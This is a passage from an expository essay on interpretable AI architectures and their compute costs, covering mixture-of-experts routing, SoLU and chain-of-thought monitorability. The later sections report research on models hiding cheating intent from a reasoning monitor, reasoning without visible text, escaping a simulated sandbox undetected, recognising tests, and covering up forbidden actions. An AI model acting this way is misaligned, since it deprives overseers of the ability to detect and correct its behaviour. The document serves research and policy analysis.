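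An expert may handle several subjects because subjects that rarely occur together can share it without interfering. Training also usually penalises routers that use some experts much more than others. If a batch covers only a few subjects, this penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts. Some parts of a model may have little specialisation of any kind, since *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that serves every domain.

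Ye and colleagues agree that single experts have mixed meanings, and propose reading the path a token takes through several layers instead. In gpt-oss-20b, they grouped tokens that had the same top expert in all nine layers from the eighth to the sixteenth. The groups were coherent and crossed languages. For example, one contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. But with 32 experts per layer, there are 32^9 possible paths through nine layers, or about 3.5 × 10^13, so a list of their meanings could be as unmanageable as the list of paths through attention heads.

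A combination of experts within a layer can also have a meaning that the individual experts don't. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a post about models made of tiny experts, gives the example that one expert alone could stand for "dog", another for "cat", and both together for "bird". OLMoE can pick 8 of a layer's 64 experts in about 4.4 billion ways.

### Explaining the router's choice

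The router is much simpler than the other unexplained part. Its scores are linear in its input, so we can divide the difference between two experts' scores among the earlier parts of the model, just as we divide a logit. Ye and colleagues show mathematically that a router for 32 experts uses at most 32 directions of the vector it receives, so the rest of that vector can't affect the choice of experts on any input. They also found that the part the router uses contains little information about a token's identity or language, except in the first and last layers.

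Knowing which directions the router uses doesn't explain what those directions mean. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) show that because the router is linear, tokens with similar vectors must go to similar experts. They conclude that explaining specialisation is at least as hard as explaining the vectors, which nobody can do in dense models either. It may be harder, since tokens with very different vectors can also go to the same experts. In deeper layers of some models, prompts on unrelated subjects went to almost the same set of experts.

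*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) gives the routers a separate record of 128 numbers that the experts can't read. Each layer adds to the record, so its effect on a later routing decision is an exact sum of what earlier layers wrote. In trained models, removing the record's contribution changed the chosen pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in one model family and 69.9% in another. The record added less than 1% to the computation and changed perplexity by +0.19% and −0.06%, respectively. But the ordinary stream still influences the choice, and the sum shows which layer favoured an expert without explaining why. A gradient-based method also predicted the effects of deleting entries better than the exact contributions did.

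### Whether the savings survive

Routing saves computation because the model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, typically 2 to 15%. In Park and colleagues' benchmarks, OLMoE averaged 50.2% after training on 100 billion tokens, using 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters per token. That score is halfway between those of the dense models with 1.3 and 3.8 billion parameters, so OLMoE performed like a dense model of about 2.2 billion. This estimate is approximate because OLMoE was trained on different text. All 6.9 billion parameters still have to be held in memory.

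Monet was trained on the same number of tokens and scored 47.8% with 1.4 billion parameters, below both OLMoE and the dense model of similar size. Its experts are split so finely that it can't skip any, so it loses the mechanism that reduces computation. MoE-X still skips experts, but its experts are large and its readable units are neurons. Even these neurons cover the chess board poorly, with an average F1 of 0.43 for the best neuron.

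More moderate changes may help both interpretability and capability. Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons in models that use a smaller share of their experts, and developers have been moving toward such models for efficiency. There is probably a limit, because Lasy and colleagues, citing scaling laws that they did not test, say that making routing interpretable just by adding experts takes more of them than is optimal for computation. No one appears to have trained a series of MoEs with ever smaller experts and measured both loss and interpretability under a strict test, which would show where further gains in interpretability start to worsen loss.

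*Interpretable by Construction* extends PEER and Monet with pools of tiny experts, each simple enough to characterise directly. Without supervision, the pools have specialised in subjects such as code, biomedical text and academic citations. But the runs so far have used fewer than a billion parameters and taken less than a day on one or two GPUs. Its developer does not yet claim that each expert has a single meaning, and wants to see the design work with at least 8 billion parameters before trusting it to scale.

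## Whether AI developers would accept the cost

Companies' actions are better evidence on this question than their statements. Developers of the strongest models have adopted SwiGLU, mixtures of experts and multiple residual streams because each improved performance. None appears to have announced giving up capability to make a network easier to decompose. Guide Labs did accept a loss of capability when it built Steerling-8B, but the company sells interpretability.

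### The cost as a delay

A compute multiplier is easier to judge as a length of time. AI gets cheaper every year, so a developer that waits long enough can afford a costlier design at the capability it wanted. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a design that needs m times the computation becomes affordable after t years, where g^t = m. This gives

delay in years = ln(m) / ln(g)

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a design that needs 15% more computation is 20 days behind (ln(1.15)/ln(13) = 0.054 years). The table repeats the calculation for other designs and for two slower rates.

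| Design | Multiplier | Delay at 13-fold a year | At 4.7-fold | At 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor transformer, counting only the extra text | 1.04 | 6 days | 9 days | 13 days |
| Tensor transformer, Riggs's pessimistic estimate | 1.15 | 20 days | 33 days | 46 days |
| Small attention-only model | 2 | 3.2 months | 5.4 months | 7.6 months |
| PRISM, highest estimate | 5 | 7.5 months | 12.5 months | 18 months |
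| Sparse weights, lowest estimate | 100 | 1.8 years | 3.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Sparse weights, highest estimate | 1,000 | 2.7 years | 4.5 years | 6.3 years |

The 13-fold rate is an average, and the decline slows with time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology lower the price. Rates differ between tests. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, fell 725-fold in under 18 months. At that pace, falling costs would offset a 100-fold increase in about a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics test and 3.23-fold for another.

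All of these figures describe the cost of running a model, so they suit a design that makes every answer more expensive better than one that makes training more expensive. Running costs also fall when developers fit the same ability into a smaller model or accept lower profits. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's post, pointed out that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, which lowers prices without any gain in efficiency. Training efficiency alone has probably improved more slowly, so the last column assumes a threefold gain each year, a rate chosen for illustration rather than measured.

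The formula also assumes that the multiplier stays the same as models grow and that both designs benefit equally from new chips and methods. The second assumption is doubtful for sparse weights, because chipmakers mostly improve the circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. Because the ordinary design keeps improving, a company that is 20 days behind this year will still be 20 days behind next year.

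A delay of six days or even a month is small compared with the time it takes to plan, train and test a large model, but it looks larger to the engineers who choose the design. Researchers wrote a paper about a way of encoding word positions that saves 3.4% of computation, and a 4% increase would cancel that saving. A developer could avoid the delay by spending more money. On a training run that costs a billion dollars, 4% is $40 million and 15% is $150 million, and the same percentage would be added to the cost of every answer the model gave.

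No developer of the largest models could buy 100 times as many chips, so a design that needs 100 times the compute would take much longer to train. By the time a developer using it reached a given level of ability, its rivals would be selling equally capable models for about a hundredth of the cost. OpenAI's researchers do not expect their sparse models to reach the frontier. Whether developers would accept the extra compute is therefore an open question mainly for designs that need between a few percent more and twice as much.

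### SoLU

Anthropic tested a design at the low end of that range. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the activation function in a transformer's MLPs so that more neurons would each respond to a single recognisable thing. Their function, SoLU, does not make the output an exact sum, but it addresses the same trade-off between how easily people can read a model and how well it performs.

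An ordinary activation function treats each neuron separately. SoLU multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by its softmax share of the whole layer, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. Pre-activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), while four values of 1 all shrink to 0.25. A concept keeps most of its strength if it strongly activates one neuron but loses most of it if it is spread thinly over many. This encourages the network to give each concept its own neuron during training.

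The SoLU activation function alone made neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function removed this loss. With the LayerNorm, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

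To measure the benefit, the researchers took 60 random neurons from each model. Three of the researchers, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at passages that activated it strongly without knowing which kind of model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, a nine-point gap could easily be chance.

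The added LayerNorm also brought back part of what SoLU was meant to remove. For example, SoLU turns pre-activations of (1, 1, 0, 0), a weak pattern spread over two neurons, into (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which someone inspecting the neurons might ignore. It turns a much stronger pattern, (4, 4, 0, 0), into (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0). LayerNorm then removes this difference in size, turning both into (1, 1, −1, −1), apart from the learned constants, so later layers receive the weak pattern at the same strength as the strong one.

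Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models used this route to carry many features that were not visible in the SoLU activations. One of them sorted about a thousand passages that activated a neuron for the words "left" and "right". Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the researchers thought the effect too striking to be an accident. They warned that looking only at the SoLU activations could give a false sense of understanding the whole layer.

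The researchers had two versions of the design. The first made neurons clearer but needed 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters for the same performance. The second needed no extra parameters but hid some features, and they used it for most of their experiments. The researchers, who worked at a developer that takes interpretability seriously, explained that large models already cost millions of dollars to train, and that asking a company to spend millions more for equal performance would be "a tough sell", however dramatic the gain in interpretability.

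No developer appears to have reported using SoLU in a commercial model. This doesn't show that companies refuse even interpretability improvements that don't reduce capability, because the improvement itself came into doubt. It shrank in the largest model, and Anthropic's researchers later added a note saying that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. The measure covered only strong activations, but a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many others when weakly active. A developer deciding about bilinear layers today would likewise need to know whether the benefit survives at full size, on a measure that the design can't satisfy by moving the difficulty to something the measure doesn't cover.

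### Readable reasoning

SoLU is an old case that nobody relied on for safety, but developers do rely on readable reasoning. Current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model, called a monitor, can search that text for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes the text as a learned representation whose contents depend on the pressures that shape it. The text does not decompose the model's computation, but monitors catch more misbehaviour by reading it than by watching only the model's actions. Keeping the text informative can make the model less capable.

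OpenAI calls this cost the monitorability tax, and its researchers have described two forms of it. One appears in *CoT Monitoring*, where they rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor approved of. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but too much taught it to keep cheating while hiding its intent from the monitor. The tax here is the benefits developers give up by keeping strong training pressure off the chain of thought.

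OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared models that spanned a hundredfold range of pretraining computation, letting each one reason for different lengths of time. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it was slightly less capable and used more computation for each answer. OpenAI described this extra computation as a tax, and wrote that "it may become necessary to pay such a tax" as models improve and people use them where more is at stake. A few months earlier, researchers from several companies had recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers consider how their decisions affect readable reasoning.

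These statements concern what developers should do or might have to do, and the record since then is less encouraging. In September 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported safety researchers' view that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), OpenAI has reported that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic similarly found that its own Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

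The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, sees a general trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind it, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results:

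- Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes.
- Newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- Testers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models.

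The last figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

The decline of readable reasoning doesn't prove that developers would reject an exact design that requires only a small sacrifice. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss reason better without writing, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make it easier for a model to control what its reasoning shows. OpenAI expects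 models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. To avoid the effect of pretraining, a developer would have to accept a higher loss, and because the purpose of pretraining is to lower the loss, that is a much larger sacrifice than a fixed 4 or 15%.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and argues that such architectural changes further increase the reasoning a model does without writing it down. If the report is right, OpenAI chose an architecture that hid more of the model's reasoning in return for capability. Outsiders can't tell how much less capable a more readable alternative would have been, but this choice is still the nearest thing to a direct test of whether a developer would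 accept such a loss.

However, some of the lost readability may be easy to recover. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that when compression or direct training against a monitor had made models' reasoning harder to monitor, further training largely reversed the damage. The method also made undamaged models easier to monitor. A developer who can repair readable reasoning this way, without changing the architecture, has less reason to accept a less capable design.

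### What interpretability teams work on

The people best placed to argue for exact designs inside these companies have mostly turned to other work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks in favour of methods that help with specific safety problems. The team acknowledged some progress on inherently interpretable models but saw no sign that they would become cheap enough for frontier models.

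Cost was only one of the team's reasons. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thought it had learned too little because it had judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity. It now wants researchers to judge methods by whether they solve tasks that stand in for real safety problems. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, in an ordinary model that they understood very incompletely.

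The exact designs have produced few results of this kind. A comparison of tensors exposed a backdoor in a one-layer image classifier, and deleting a sense vector reduced gender bias in a Backpack. Exactness helped with both of these real tasks, but the models were small. Nobody has yet used an exact decomposition of a capable model to find a problem that less demanding methods had missed. A developer would want to see such a result before giving up even a few percent of capability.

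Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its interpretability team long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact, the goal that exact designs serve most directly. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that models' reasoning has become less readable, which makes it more urgent to inspect their internals.

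Anthropic is responding to the second reason with tools for ordinary models, though that reason might seem to favour models built to be readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns a vector of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

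Such a tool has the fidelity gap that exact designs avoid. Its training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true ones, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. But the tool doesn't reduce the model's capability, and a developer can add it after the model is trained. An exact design therefore has to be worth more than the approximate tools already in use.

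### The case for reading the whole network

The turn towards short-term work may be a mistake. Google DeepMind's team says it can't rule out that more ambitious reverse engineering will succeed, and calls such work one bet among several. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that success is much more likely than most researchers think. Cammarata helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and now believes the field misread it.

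The best-known case is InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed to make sense, and researchers blamed superposition. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary improvements that others had developed to help deep layers learn. This made 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, and the result held across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars.

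Language models may have improved in the same way. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Some neurons' apparent mix of functions makes sense given how they developed. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

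If this is right, developers face a much easier choice, because the networks they already build for performance are readable enough to study directly. It would also weaken the case for several of the designs covered here, which aim to prevent or undo a tangle that may not exist. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it. Anthropic's researchers doubted their SoLU ratings for the same reason. Elhage and colleagues also noted in 2022 that large models have millions of neurons, and that identifying what each one responds to would not by itself explain the model as a whole.

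A developer can start using a new monitoring tool as soon as it exists, but has to settle most of an architecture before a training run that may take months. Elhage and colleagues therefore thought it urgent to find interpretable architectures early. If a company learned in two years that its approximate tools had failed, it would need an alternative that had already been developed and tested. Converting a finished model would shorten the wait. Fine-tuning has already removed normalisation from GPT-2 and the Swish function from a model with 1.1 billion parameters, though nobody has shown that either method works on a frontier model.

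### Competition and hardware

A delay harms a developer mainly by putting it behind its rivals. If every leading company used a design that cost 15% more, their order would stay the same and the whole field would progress some weeks later. A company that used the design alone would fall behind its rivals by the full delay. Rules or agreements that covered everyone could therefore lead developers to accept an expense that none would take on alone.

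Current proposals are more modest and concern readable reasoning instead of exact designs. draganover wants all frontier developers to publish how their models' unwritten reasoning grows as pretraining loss falls, as OpenAI has done. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Winter (2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Publishing measurements requires little of developers and would at least let customers and governments see which companies were giving up readability.

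Existing hardware and software add to the disadvantage of going first. Chips suit dense models, as the sparse-weight experiments showed, and so does the software. Bilinear attention, for example, had no specialised GPU code when Riggs tested it. Part of any measured disadvantage therefore comes from the design being unusual, and would shrink if many developers adopted it. The first developer to try it would have to pay for the software before knowing whether the design worked at scale.

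### Customers and the law

Some customers might pay for a model they could check. Amodei has written that companies don't use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. In his view, better interpretability would let developers put bounds on a model's errors and so sell it for uses that are now ruled out.

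The cost of a finished piece of work also includes retries, checking and approval by a person, as Mira, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's post, pointed out. Suppose the model accounts for 20% of the cost of a task and human checking for 80%. A design that doubles the cost of the model adds 20% to the total, so it saves money overall only if it cuts the cost of checking by more than a quarter. Savings on checking could never offset a hundredfold increase, because the model alone would cost 20 times as much as the whole task did before.

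No one has yet shown that an exact design reduces the checking a model needs. An attribution whose parts sum exactly to the output doesn't bound the model's errors, and most of these designs leave the larger part of the computation unexplained. The strongest relevant result is for the GPT-2-sized model without normalisation, where one can calculate how far the final vector can move before the prediction changes, but not whether the prediction is correct.

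The law already requires explanations in some areas. Amodei calls the opacity of AI "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessments, where lenders have to be able to explain their decisions. In the United States, for instance, applicants rejected by a lender are entitled to the specific reasons. Such a duty applies to the lender's decision and doesn't require developers to build general-purpose models in a particular way, though Amodei's example doesn't show whether other laws go further.

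Such a duty would not necessarily favour the designs described here either. An exact sum can show how much each part of an application contributed to a score, but if two parts matter only in combination, an applicant who changed one of them might not get the result the sum suggests. A lender that needs reasons can use a simple scoring formula with a few dozen inputs, which is exact, short and understandable. Legal demand for explanations may therefore keep large language models out of these decisions rather than lead developers to redesign the models.
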